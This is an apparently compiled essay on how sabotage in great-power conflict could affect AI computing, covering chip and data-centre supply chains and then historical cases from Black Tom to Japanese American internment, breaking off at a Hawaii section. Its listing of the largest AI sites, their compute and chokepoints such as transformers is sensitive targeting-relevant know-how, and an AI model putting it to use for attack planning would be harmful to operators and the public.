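# Sabotage of critical infrastructure in great-power conflict, and the risk to AI computing

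## Sabotage, espionage and what AI computing depends on

Sabotage is damage or disruption meant to weaken an opponent, done covertly or in a way that the responsible state can deny. States have used it against one another in war and in the years before war. They have usually targeted munitions plants, power lines, communications cables and, more recently, computer networks, which an economy and an army both need. Computing for artificial intelligence is a recent addition to these targets. A few companies now run AI models in buildings that draw as much electricity as a city, on chips that only a few factories can make.

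It is an open question how far a war between great powers would cut the supply of that computing. Cases since 1914 offer some evidence, because they show what attackers managed to reach and how quickly their victims recovered.

### The terms

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose loss would gravely harm a country. Governments have only recently begun to count data centres among them. The United Kingdom announced their designation as critical infrastructure in 2024, and the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity rules cover cloud and data-centre providers (Jabbour, *When data centres become targets*, World Economic Forum).

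Some attacks on infrastructure fall outside the definition of sabotage. When Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, Iranian state media described the strikes openly, and nobody had to work out who was responsible. An unexplained fire at a substation, by contrast, requires attribution, which means establishing who caused an event and whether it was deliberate.

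Espionage is secretly obtaining information for a foreign state, and it need not damage anything. Suppose an engineer at a power company commits espionage by copying the plans of a substation for a foreign intelligence service. The substation works as before, and the company may never notice. Three years later, in a crisis, the service's agents use the plans to sabotage the substation, and a district loses power. The espionage helped prepare the sabotage, but the theft alone would not have proved that an attack was coming, because the service might have wanted the plans for another reason, such as copying the equipment.

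Pre-positioning falls between espionage and sabotage. It means gaining and keeping hidden access to a network in peacetime so that one can disrupt it in a crisis. The intruders have not yet damaged anything, and when discovered they can look much like ordinary spies.

An insider is a person whose job gives them legitimate access to a site, system or secret. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and every electrician who works at a data centre is an insider. A foreign national is a person who is not a citizen of the country where they work. Naturalised citizens are therefore not foreign nationals, and most foreign nationals do not have insider access to anything sensitive. Governments under pressure have confused these categories.

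### From a chip design to a server

An AI chip starts as a design, and four American companies dominate this stage. *AI chip supply chain constraints*, an analysis by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's supply of two key chip inputs in 2025. A design is a set of files that its owner can copy to several places, so theft is a much greater threat to it than fire.

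A factory, or fab, then prints the design onto silicon wafers with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Each machine costs about $200 million, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 of the standard model in 2026 and planned to raise that capacity by 30% in 2027. It expects demand to exceed its capacity in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers are already asking about orders for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The first phase of ASML's new plant in Eindhoven is not expected to open before 2029.

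A chipmaker that lost its EUV machines would join a queue for replacements that is already years long. In a war, governments might move it to the front, but only by taking machines from other customers.

Fabs make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate, and most of its leading-edge plants are in Taiwan. A replacement fab would have to wait in ASML's queue for EUV machines. However, the four big designers used only about 12% of the advanced logic dies made in 2025, and much of the rest went into products such as phones and computers. AI companies could therefore in principle outbid phone makers for the remaining capacity if part of it were lost, but not if nearly all of it were.

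High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has no such cushion. It is a stack of memory chips placed close to the logic die so that data can move quickly between them. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. AI chips already absorb over 90% of the supply by value. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*. Makers of advanced memory also buy lithography machines from ASML, so a firm rebuilding a memory plant would compete with logic fabs for equipment.

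Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory into one AI accelerator. The leading chips rely on a TSMC process called CoWoS, which sets the parts side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. AI chips used more than 90% of this advanced packaging capacity in 2025.

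Packaging capacity, unlike lithography capacity, can grow quickly. The industry estimates that Epoch AI uses put CoWoS output at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, a nearly fivefold rise. The company that achieved this had its engineers, suppliers and existing plants intact, so this growth rate is closer to a best case for rebuilding than a forecast.

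Manufacturers then build the accelerators into servers, and operators install the servers in data centres. Ownership is less concentrated at this stage, but Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle still held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

New sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Jabbour cites an average US development cost of about $11.7 million per megawatt, or nearly $12 billion for a 1,000-megawatt site. An operator rebuilding on the same land might save time on permits and the grid connection, but lose it again if wartime buyers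 wanted the same equipment.

### What a data centre needs every hour

A finished data centre still depends on power, cooling, network links and staff, so an attacker who cannot reach the chips may be able to disrupt one of these.

AI computing's largest need is power. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. Such sites usually connect to the grid through a large power transformer, a custom-built machine that changes voltage on the transmission grid. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* gives the wait for a new transformer as more than two years in one passage and more than four in another.

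Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so operators have to shut servers down if cooling stops. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to the power the computing equipment draws. Many firms make pumps and chillers, and replacing them probably takes months rather than years.

Network links carry users' requests into a site and answers out, and they connect the site's buildings. Repair crews can usually splice a cut fibre cable on land within days. A site with several independent routes may lose little service in the meantime.

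A data centre's dependence on its staff is harder to quantify. It employs few people for its size, but some of them know its particular electrical and cooling systems, which replacements have to learn on the job. Any employee could also use their inside access for sabotage or espionage.

The servers also hold model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. The weights are valuable because whoever has them can run the model. Stealing a copy is espionage rather than sabotage, because the data centre keeps working. Destroying a data centre does not destroy the model if its owner keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere.

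### Compute stock and compute flow

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. The compute stock is the chips already installed and working, and the compute flow is the new chips added each month. An attack on a data centre reduces the stock, while an attack on a chip fabrication plant, a packaging plant or a shipping route reduces the flow.

AI chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The measure is based on specifications, and real performance varies.

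Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total had been about 16 million three months earlier, so they sold roughly 1.3 million H100e a month in late 2025. Only about 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

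The stock tripled over that year. If it was on course to triple again and the flow of new chips stopped completely, the effect would be small in the first weeks, because existing chips would go on working and AI chips generally last for several years. But after twelve months the world would have only a third of the compute it would otherwise have had.

Part of the delay comes from the time it takes to make and install chips. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Installation then takes anywhere from a few weeks to three months, so the loss of a fab would affect data centres about four to seven months later, as long as the packaging plants kept working on the dies they already had.

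The stock spreads over many sites. These were the five largest by power in Epoch AI's estimates of late November 2026:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

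The figures are rough. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That page, from earlier in November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. The biggest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. All of these sites are in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

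Colossus 2 holds slightly more AI computing power than the world was adding each month in late 2025. If the world's total triples again in 2026, roughly as Epoch AI expects, the site will hold about 3% of it at the end of the year, and all five sites together will hold about a tenth. The largest site's share is not clearly rising. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, but a total that triples each year doubles almost as fast, about every seven and a half months.

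An event that barely reduced the world's AI computing could take away two-fifths of one developer's. Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and around 500,000 of those were on one campus.

### Four questions for every case

Munitions depots, power grids and data centres have little in common as machinery. Four questions make it possible to compare attacks on them.

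1. Who had access? The answer may be an employee, a contractor, a hired stranger or a hacker on another continent. AI sites complicate it, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. The AI developer, the cloud company that owns the chips and the firms that maintain the building may each have insiders at the same place.

2. What did the victim lose, and for how long? Damage and lost service can come apart. A cloud company may move its customers' work elsewhere within hours, though the burnt building takes two years to replace. And a fault at an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia in October 2025 disrupted banking, logistics and government operations without wrecking anything.

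3. How did anyone establish the cause? The Virginia outage appeared to be a software fault, yet for a customer whose service had stopped it would have looked the same as an attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute treats it as a warning about fragile hardware, although a software fault is weak evidence about transformers or copper. Evidence of sabotage also varies in strength, from a court conviction, through an intelligence agency's public statement, down to a suspicious coincidence.

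4. What did the response cost? Guards, spare equipment and duplicate sites cost money, and screening slows hiring. Some governments have also dismissed, prosecuted or interned people because of their nationality or ancestry. Those people bore most of that cost, but their employers and adopted countries lost their work as well.

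## German sabotage in the United States, 1914–1917

Germany began sabotaging American munitions in 1915, two years before the two countries went to war. Although the United States was neutral, its manufacturers were arming Germany's enemies. They could sell weapons to any country that could pay, but in practice only Britain, France and Russia could collect what they bought, because the British navy had blockaded Germany's ports. *The Kaiser Sows Destruction* (Warner, 2002) recounts that the German ambassador protested to Washington without success.

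Much of the trade passed through New York Harbor. HistoryNet estimates that about three-quarters of the American ammunition bound for the Allies left from one railroad terminal there, Black Tom in Jersey City.

### The German network

On 26 January 1915 Berlin cabled its military attaché in Washington, Franz von Papen, confirming that he could attack "every kind of factory for supplying munitions of war". The British intercepted the cable, which is the campaign's earliest surviving order. Papen had no training in covert work and achieved little.

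A naval officer, Franz von Rintelen, arrived in New York in April with a Swiss passport and had more success. The blockade had trapped about 80 German ships in the harbour, and Rintelen recruited their idle crews to make firebombs in a workshop on one of the ships. He later claimed that Irish dock workers had planted the bombs on Allied ships. The dock workers were insiders, since their jobs took them into the holds. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sabotage in New York Harbor* reports that Rintelen also paid bribes to get his people onto the piers, and credits him with attacks on 36 ships.

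American authorities were badly placed to stop German sabotage. No federal law prohibited sabotage or espionage in peacetime, and no federal agency had the power to investigate a foreign conspiracy that crossed state lines. After a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania in May 1915, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the Secret Service to watch German diplomats. Its officers got their best evidence on 24 July, when they took a briefcase that the commercial attaché, Heinrich Albert, had left on a New York streetcar. It held details of a $40 million operation combining spying, propaganda and sabotage, according to American Heritage's *The Thrifty Spy On The Sixth Avenue El*. The British caught Rintelen on his way home that summer, and Washington expelled Papen later in the year. An American court eventually jailed Rintelen on charges that included an antitrust offence for inducing dock workers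 to strike.

The New York police broke up most of what remained of the ship-bombing ring in early 1916. They relied on German-speaking detectives stationed in dockside taverns to listen to sailors. Warner notes that the police needed Germans to catch German saboteurs. About 2.5 million German immigrants lived in the United States at the time.

Some of Rintelen's contacts escaped the arrests and, in Warner's account, turned from attacking ships to attacking the factories and depots that supplied them. They were a loose group of officers, immigrants and adventurers. Boghardt (2007), reviewing Chad Millman's *The Detonators*, points out that they had some freedom to choose their missions, so investigators often could not tell who was ultimately responsible for an attack.

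### The Black Tom explosion

The Black Tom terminal stood on a peninsula nearly a mile long. On the night of 29–30 July 1916, its yard held 39 rail cars of dangerous cargo, according to *Lehigh Valley R. Co. v. Allied Machinery Co. of America* (Ward, 1921), an appeal ruling in one of the many lawsuits that followed. Eleven cars held high explosives, seventeen held cannon ammunition, and the others carried fuses, nitrocellulose and flammable liquids. A barge at the pier held 50 tons of TNT. The barge's owner had reportedly tied it up there, against safety rules, to save a $25 mooring fee.

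Almost anyone could enter the Black Tom terminal, which had no gates and could be reached by land at one end and by water on the other three sides. Six railroad guards patrolled it at night, along with four guards paid by the Russian and British governments, according to *The Black Tom Explosion* (2025). As customers, the two governments were evidently worried about their cargo.

A small fire broke out in one of the ammunition cars. Some guards fled, and hardly anyone tried to put it out. Federal rules required the railroad to isolate burning or threatened cars quickly, but the yard had no locomotive, so engines had to come from two and a half miles away. In another appeal ruling, *Lehigh Valley R. Co. v. State of Russia*, Manton (1927) found that the fire had spread to cars of TNT by the time the engines arrived. The barge exploded shortly after two in the morning, and a second large explosion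 followed in the yard half an hour later.

The blasts broke windows across lower Manhattan and woke people in Maryland. US Deadly Events' *1916 — July 30, Explosion/Sabotage, Black Tom Island, NY Bay, Jersey City, NJ* gives estimates of four to seven deaths, a low number largely because the blasts happened at night. The damage came to about $20 million, including $100,000 for the Statue of Liberty, whose torch has been closed to visitors ever since.

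Officials quickly decided the explosion was an accident. Police arrested railroad managers within a day and questioned guards who had lit smoky fires to keep mosquitoes away. The head of the Bureau of Investigation, the forerunner of the FBI, passed on a preliminary opinion that it was accidental. The New York Times reported on 31 July that all the investigating bodies had ruled out foreign plotters.

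Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1916 Black Tom Explosion in Jersey City* offers three reasons for the mistake:

- Black Tom had already had three smaller explosions and was notorious for ignoring safety rules, so an accident was the obvious guess.
- Local, state and federal agencies shared the investigation and had no system for pooling what they knew.
- It was an election year, and neither Wilson nor his opponent wanted a reason to go to war with Germany.

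Warner, however, writes that local authorities blamed German saboteurs within days. The contemporary newspaper report and the Bureau's opinion fit the accident story better. Still, officials had grounds for suspicion, because in the previous year and a half police had arrested one German for trying to blow up a railway bridge in Maine and another for building bombs to use against ships.

The railroad had an interest in whether the fire was deliberate, because cargo owners were suing it for negligence. The trial judge in the machinery company's case told the jury that lax control over who entered the yard mattered only if someone had started the fire deliberately. The railroad argued in that case that the cargo had caught fire by itself, although it had admitted in two other lawsuits that the fire was arson. By 1927 nobody in the Russian case disputed the arson, and the railroad still had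 to pay for the lost explosives. An operator could thus be liable for poor protection even when an enemy had set the fire.

### The Kingsland fire

On 11 January 1917 fire destroyed a shell-assembly plant at Kingsland, New Jersey, about eight miles from Black Tom. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the Canadian Car and Foundry Company and was filling contracts for the Allies. Explosions threw shells high into the air, and thousands of people fled. The shells had no fuses, which helps explain why the fire apparently killed nobody.

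The company had guarded its plant more carefully than the railroad had guarded Black Tom. By most accounts it had fenced the plant, and guards checked workers at the entrance. But the fire started inside, at a bench where an employee named Fiodor Wozniak was cleaning shell cases. Wozniak was an immigrant from Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, and suspicion soon fell on him.

The location of the fire was weak evidence against Wozniak, because workers cleaned the shells with flammable liquid and a spark from a machine could have started a fire at the same bench. If he did start it deliberately, the fence and guards would not have stopped him, because he was allowed to be there.

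### Twenty-three years to a verdict

After the war the United States and Germany set up the Mixed Claims Commission to settle American claims for wartime damage. Each government appointed a commissioner, and an umpire decided when the two disagreed. *Preliminary Inventory of Records Relating to United States Claims* (Ulibarri and Heppner, 1962) counts 153 claims arising from Black Tom and Kingsland, for losses of about $23 million.

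Because the United States had been neutral in 1916, the claimants had to prove that the German government or its agents had caused the particular fires. In October 1930 the commission dismissed the claims. It accepted that Germany had authorised a sabotage campaign and sent men to carry it out, but it found no conclusive evidence linking those men to either fire. The commission called two former German agents who had testified for the Americans "liars, not presumptive but proven".

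One of the two witnesses was Paul Hilken, a Baltimore shipping executive who said he had been the saboteurs' paymaster. On Christmas Day 1930 he searched his house again and found a January 1917 copy of Blue Book magazine. *The Explosion and the Testimony* (Nelson, 2012) describes a message to Hilken that the other witness, Fred Herrmann, had written across the magazine's pages in invisible ink and coded pinpricks. Herrmann mentioned the earlier attack on the "Jersey City Terminal" and asked for $25,000 to pay for another.

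In 1932 the umpire said that the message, if genuine, would settle both cases, according to *Litigation of the Sabotage Claims Against Germany* (1941). Both sides hired experts to study the ink and the ageing of the paper, and the commission's exhibits included issues of the magazines *Ranch Romances* and *Breezy Stories* that the experts had used for comparison. The message had turned up weeks after the commission rejected Hilken's testimony, which was bound to arouse suspicion.

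The American side also argued that perjury and suppressed evidence had misled the commission in 1930. The commission ruled in 1933 that it could reopen a case, and three years later it allowed new briefs and evidence on whether to reopen this one. In July 1936 German and American negotiators met in Munich and agreed that Germany would pay half the principal plus interest, but Germany then refused to sign the statement needed to put the deal into effect.

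The German commissioner withdrew on 1 March 1939. On 15 June the umpire, US Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts, overturned the 1930 decision and held Germany liable for both fires. A digest of the ruling, *1939* (2013), reports that he found Germany had offered false evidence on important points. In October the commission awarded $21,157,000, or nearly $50 million with interest.

Hitler's government refused to pay. In 1953, West Germany agreed to pay $95 million, including interest, in instalments over 26 years. Warner and the New York Public Library's *New York on the Front Line* date the last payment to 1979, but Boghardt dates it to 1 April 1978.

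### What historians still dispute

The 1939 ruling is weaker evidence than a unanimous one would have been, because only Americans were left on the commission when it decided, though Germany had chosen to leave. Germany's offer at Munich shows it was prepared to pay something, but it could have made the offer for diplomatic reasons without accepting blame.

Writers usually name Kurt Jahnke, Lothar Witzke and Michael Kristoff as the Black Tom saboteurs. According to *German Spies Detonated 2 Million Pounds of Explosives* (2025), Jahnke was a German-American who had served in the US Marines, and Witzke was a German naval officer who had escaped from internment in Chile. Kristoff was a 23-year-old immigrant from Austria-Hungary and a former US soldier who worked for German agents for cash. None of them appears to have had a job at the terminal. By the time of the attack, the British had been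 holding Rintelen for about a year, and the site had no gate, so Smithsonian Magazine's suggestion that Rintelen's bribes got Kristoff in seems doubtful.

Boghardt doubts that Jahnke, Witzke or Kristoff caused the explosion. Jahnke and Witzke worked from San Francisco, and historians disagree about whether they could have crossed the country and returned in time to keep their alibis. Doctors later diagnosed Kristoff with an intellectual disability, and Boghardt thinks he was probably incapable of a major act of sabotage. The evidence against him is mostly circumstantial. His landlord recalled him coming home at night with filthy hands and smelling of fuel. Police arrested him a month after the explosion and released him for lack of evidence.

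Few German records remain to settle the matter, because the General Staff destroyed many of them in 1919. The intercepted cable is strong evidence that Germany ordered a campaign, and the commission accepted this in 1930 even though it decided in Germany's favour. Germany was probably responsible for Black Tom, but it is still uncertain who lit the fire. It is unclear whether most of the other suspicious fires of the period were even deliberate. Boghardt stresses that accidents were common in the fast-growing munitions industry, and that investigators could conclusively attribute hardly any explosions to sabotage. In April 1917, for example, an explosion at a plant in Eddystone, Pennsylvania, killed more than a hundred workers, and nobody has established its cause.

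### The effect on Allied supplies

The campaign barely reduced the flow of munitions. By a commonly cited estimate, American munitions exports rose from about $40 million in 1914 to nearly $1.3 billion in 1916. The commission's awards for Black Tom and Kingsland, before interest, total less than 2% of the value of the 1916 exports.

Henry Landau, a former British intelligence officer who had helped the American claimants, gave a much higher estimate of the damage. He counted 43 factories with mysterious fires or explosions and about four dozen ships carrying bombs between early 1915 and spring 1917. He put the total damage over these more than two years at $150 million, or about 12% of one year's exports. His total probably includes many accidents. Warner, who cites these figures, still concludes that the attacks did little damage to the American economy or the Allied war effort.

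The loss could have mattered more to Russia than to the Allies as a whole. Warner notes that the Black Tom munitions were bound for Russia, whose army was running short in the following months, and suggests that they might have eased the shortage. But the fire destroyed only what was waiting in the yard that night. The factories that had made the munitions were still working, so the Allies lost a smaller share of the trade than the large share the terminal handled.

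The sabotage harmed Germany politically out of proportion to the damage it caused. Reports of it helped turn Americans against Germany. But submarine attacks and the Zimmermann Telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico territory in the American Southwest, did more to bring the United States into the war in April 1917.

### New laws and the treatment of Germans

Congress passed the Espionage Act in June 1917. The Act, which remains the basis of American espionage law, also made it a crime to obstruct military recruitment, and prosecutors used it against people who had only spoken against the war. The socialist leader Eugene Debs was sentenced to ten years in prison for a speech. In April 1918 Congress passed the Sabotage Act, which set penalties of up to 30 years in prison for deliberately damaging war materials or the factories and transport that supplied them. It applied only in wartime,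 so it would not have covered Black Tom or Kingsland.

The government also restricted German nationals as a group, under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. From April 1917, German men aged 14 and over who had not become US citizens needed a permit to go near munitions factories, and in November the government extended the rule to docks and waterfronts. About 250,000 men had to register and carry identity cards, and German women had to register from 1918. Federal officers arrested about 6,300 people. The army held about 2,000 civilians in camps in Georgia and Utah, equal to less than 1% of the number of men who registered.

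These measures came too late to catch Germany's principal undercover agents, who had left for Mexico in the spring of 1917, before registration began. Registration would not have covered Kristoff or Wozniak either, because it did not apply to subjects of Austria-Hungary. Codebreaking, a narrower method, worked better against Witzke. American forces caught him after he crossed back from Mexico, and Army codebreakers read a message he was carrying, which helped to convict him.

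Ordinary German immigrants suffered most of the consequences of the sabotage. Warner describes a wave of vigilantism in which thousands of people denounced their immigrant neighbours, though the great majority of German-Americans were loyal and many fought for the United States in 1918. The suspicion outlasted the war, and President Franklin Roosevelt said "We don't want any more Black Toms" when he defended interning Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

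## Saboteurs and internment in the United States, 1941–1945

Roosevelt made his remark about Black Tom to John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, who had represented the American claimants in that case for much of the 1930s. Germany again sent agents to the United States. Thirty-three people who had spied for it were convicted in 1941, and eight saboteurs landed from submarines in June 1942. None of these 41 people was of Japanese ancestry. Yet that year the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast as possible spies and saboteurs.

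### The Duquesne spy ring

The press named the spy ring after Frederick Duquesne, a South African-born adventurer in his sixties who hated the British. Police had arrested him in 1917 with a file of newspaper clippings about bombs on ships. He was probably not the leader. Batvinis writes in *The First Victory* (2020) that the 33 came from four separate rings, and the *Humanities* article "Nazi Spies in America!" (2024) calls his involvement marginal.

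Most of the members were useful to Germany because of their jobs. Biographies in the FBI's *Duquesne Spy Ring* show that ten worked aboard ships, as cooks, stewards, a butcher and a barber. They carried messages abroad or reported on sailings, and one cook obtained blueprints showing the gun positions on a liner. A few members had access to industrial secrets:

- Herman Lang worked for the maker of the Norden bombsight, an aiming device for bombers and one of the most secret American weapons. On a visit to Germany in 1938 he reconstructed the plans from memory.
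- Everett Roeder, an engineer at Sperry Gyroscope, designed confidential equipment for the army and navy.
- Carl Reuper, an inspector at Westinghouse, used his job to obtain photographs of defence materials.
- Gustav Kaercher designed power plants for an electricity company, though the FBI does not report that he passed on anything about them.

Edmund Heine, a former car executive, collected facts about American aircraft from magazines, trade journals and the World's Fair. He also wrote to one manufacturer, claiming that he wanted to settle a bet about a plane, and its public-relations office replied. An appeal court overturned his espionage conviction in 1945 because all his information was public.

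At least 25 of the 33 were US citizens. According to the FBI, 23 had naturalised, two were American by birth and four were foreign nationals. A Frenchman claimed citizenship through his father, and the biographies do not give the citizenship of the other three. A ban on foreign nationals in sensitive jobs would not have covered most of the ring. But it could have stopped the most damaging leak, because Lang gave away the bombsight in 1938, a year before he became a citizen.

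The FBI exposed the ring through William Sebold, a German-born American who had once worked at an aircraft plant. German intelligence officers pressed him to become a spy while he was visiting his mother in Germany in 1939. The FBI writes that he feared for his family, and Humanities adds that the Germans threatened to reveal a smuggling conviction that could have cost him his citizenship. Sebold agreed, but told an American consulate about the recruitment. He returned to New York in February 1940 as a double agent, carrying instructions for Roeder, Duquesne and a courier named Lilly Stein. The Germans had also told him to contact Lang.

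FBI agents built a radio station on Long Island and exchanged messages with Germany in Sebold's name for 16 months. Germany was struggling to get money to its agents and asked Sebold for ideas. He suggested a sham engineering company with a bank account, which made him the ring's paymaster as well as its link to Germany. The spies came to his office to hand over secrets and collect their pay while the FBI filmed them through a two-way mirror, as the FBI's *The Duquesne Spy Ring* describes.

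Sebold had to send Germany some accurate information to remain credible. Batvinis describes a secret committee that decided what he could send and sometimes held back details of a convoy until its ships had time to change course.

Some of the spies were also interested in sabotage. Duquesne told Sebold how to start fires in factories, and another member brought him dynamite. The FBI arrested the group in June 1941 before any of them carried out an attack. Batvinis thinks German espionage in the United States never recovered. Humanities describes most of the agents as amateurs and notes that Germany had neglected its American network in the 1930s to avoid antagonising the United States again. Both could be right, since Germany had little to replace even a poor network.

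Sebold had the same background as most of the people he exposed. If the government had barred German-born citizens from its service as security risks, it would have lost its best source on German spies.

### Operation Pastorius

Germany intended its next operation for sabotage from the start. In the spring of 1942 its military intelligence service trained eight men near Berlin to attack American war production. They visited German aluminium and magnesium plants, railway shops, canals and locks to study the kinds of site they were to damage, according to the FBI's *George John Dasch and the Nazi Saboteurs*. All eight had lived in the United States, but none had a job at a target.

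The first four landed on Long Island shortly after midnight on 13 June, with explosives for a planned two-year campaign. An unarmed Coast Guardsman met them on the beach. He pretended to accept a bribe, then reported them. His colleagues found the buried explosives, but the men had already caught a train to New York City. The other four landed unseen in Florida four days later.

George Dasch, who led the Long Island group, then betrayed the operation to the FBI. He telephoned its New York office on 14 June, and on 19 June he called its headquarters from a Washington hotel and surrendered. With his help, agents had arrested all the others by 27 June. The saboteurs had damaged nothing and had spent only $612 of the $175,200 they had brought.

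It is unclear how seriously the FBI took Dasch's first call. The FBI writes that headquarters knew about it, but *Military Tribunals* (Fisher, 2002) finds no evidence that the New York agent's memo reached Washington. Without Dasch, the FBI would have had the Long Island explosives but probably would not have known the men's names or that a second group had landed.

Officials at first expected to try the men in an ordinary court. Fisher gives two reasons why they changed their minds. First, an open trial would have revealed that submarines could reach the coast undetected and that Dasch had turned himself in, when the public was crediting the FBI with brilliant detective work. Second, the available penalties seemed too light. The sabotage law allowed up to 30 years in prison, but Attorney General Francis Biddle doubted that landing with explosives counted as attempted sabotage, and conspiracy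 carried only three years.

Roosevelt instead appointed a military commission of seven generals, which met in secret and sentenced all eight to death. He reduced the sentences of Dasch and Ernest Burger, who had cooperated, to prison terms. The army executed the other six on 8 August, less than two months after the first landing.

Their lawyers had meanwhile asked the Supreme Court to grant the men a civilian trial. The court heard the case in a special summer session and rejected the request on 31 July, but it did not publish its reasons until 29 October, when six of the men were dead. *Ex parte Quirin* distinguished soldiers in uniform, whom an enemy may hold as prisoners of war, from fighters who cross the lines in civilian clothes to destroy property. It held that a military commission could try such fighters, even if they were American citizens.

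The opinion was unanimous, but Fisher's archival research shows that the justices disagreed about the reasoning and nearly published separate opinions. Justice William Douglas later called it "unfortunate" that the court had taken the case. Justice Felix Frankfurter consulted Frederick Wiener, an expert on military law. Wiener agreed that the men had no right to a jury, but he considered part of Roosevelt's order plainly illegal because it bypassed the legal review that Congress required. In 2001 President George W. Bush used Roosevelt's order as a model for military trials of suspected terrorists.

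At most two of the eight saboteurs were American citizens. Herbert Haupt had come to the country as a small child and gained citizenship through his father, though the government argued that he had given it up. The FBI writes that Burger naturalised in 1933, but the Supreme Court said it was undisputed that everyone except Haupt was a German citizen.

The FBI investigated many other reports of sabotage during the war and writes that it found no case in which an enemy was responsible. The incidents it could explain resulted from vandalism, resentment, boredom and children's curiosity. The FBI was judging its own success, but nobody has since produced evidence of enemy sabotage comparable to the evidence for Black Tom.

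### Removal from the West Coast

On 19 February 1942, seven weeks after the Duquesne sentences, Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which allowed the army to exclude anyone from areas it chose. Lieutenant General John DeWitt, the army commander on the West Coast, used it to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry from the region. The army sent them to temporary centres and then to ten guarded camps, mostly in remote parts of the interior.

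About two-thirds of the interned people of Japanese descent were American citizens by birth. Most of the others were immigrants whom American law barred from naturalising because they were Asian, so their foreign nationality was not evidence of disloyalty.

In his recommendation, DeWitt called the Japanese "an enemy race" and said that their American-born children remained suspect. He conceded that no sabotage had taken place, but called this "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken". A disciplined network might indeed have waited for an invasion. But DeWitt would also have treated an act of sabotage as proof of danger, so nothing Japanese Americans did could have counted in their favour.

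The strongest defence of the removal at the time was that it was urgent. Japan was winning across the Pacific, and many of America's aircraft plants and shipyards were on the West Coast. Defenders argued that some residents were probably loyal to Japan and that the army could not identify them quickly. If the army waited, a few people might help a raid that crippled war production, whereas it could later release anyone it had removed by mistake. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in 1943, when it upheld a curfew on Japanese Americans.

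Two intelligence reports had already cast doubt on it. Curtis Munson, a businessman whom Roosevelt's private intelligence network sent to the West Coast in autumn 1941, reported that the great majority of Japanese Americans were loyal. He did expect some sabotage, mostly by agents sent from Japan, and he was alarmed that dams, bridges and power stations had no guards. Guards would have protected these sites against saboteurs of any ancestry.

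In January 1942, Kenneth Ringle, a Japanese-speaking naval intelligence officer in Los Angeles, reported that less than 3% of Japanese Americans and Japanese residents, or about 3,500 people nationwide, might act as saboteurs or agents. The authorities had already detained or identified the most dangerous, so he recommended judging people individually. Even if the full 3% were dangerous, the army would have removed more than 30 harmless people for each dangerous one.

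Individual hearings were slow but feasible. British tribunals examined about 74,000 Germans and Austrians in roughly six months at the start of the war, although Britain interned many of them anyway when it feared invasion in 1940. The American government mostly judged Germans and Italians case by case, even after Pastorius. In the original version of his final report, DeWitt wrote that no amount of time would have made it possible to separate the loyal from the disloyal, so his argument did not depend on a shortage of time. The War Department had him revise the passage, and officers burned copies of the original.

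Families often had only days to sell or store what they owned. One San Francisco family lost its house because it could not pay the mortgage while held in a camp, according to the National WWII Museum's *Japanese Americans and the Wartime Experience in Hawaii*. A study for a later federal commission estimated the uncompensated losses of property and income at $149 million to $370 million in 1945 dollars.

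### The comparison with Hawaii

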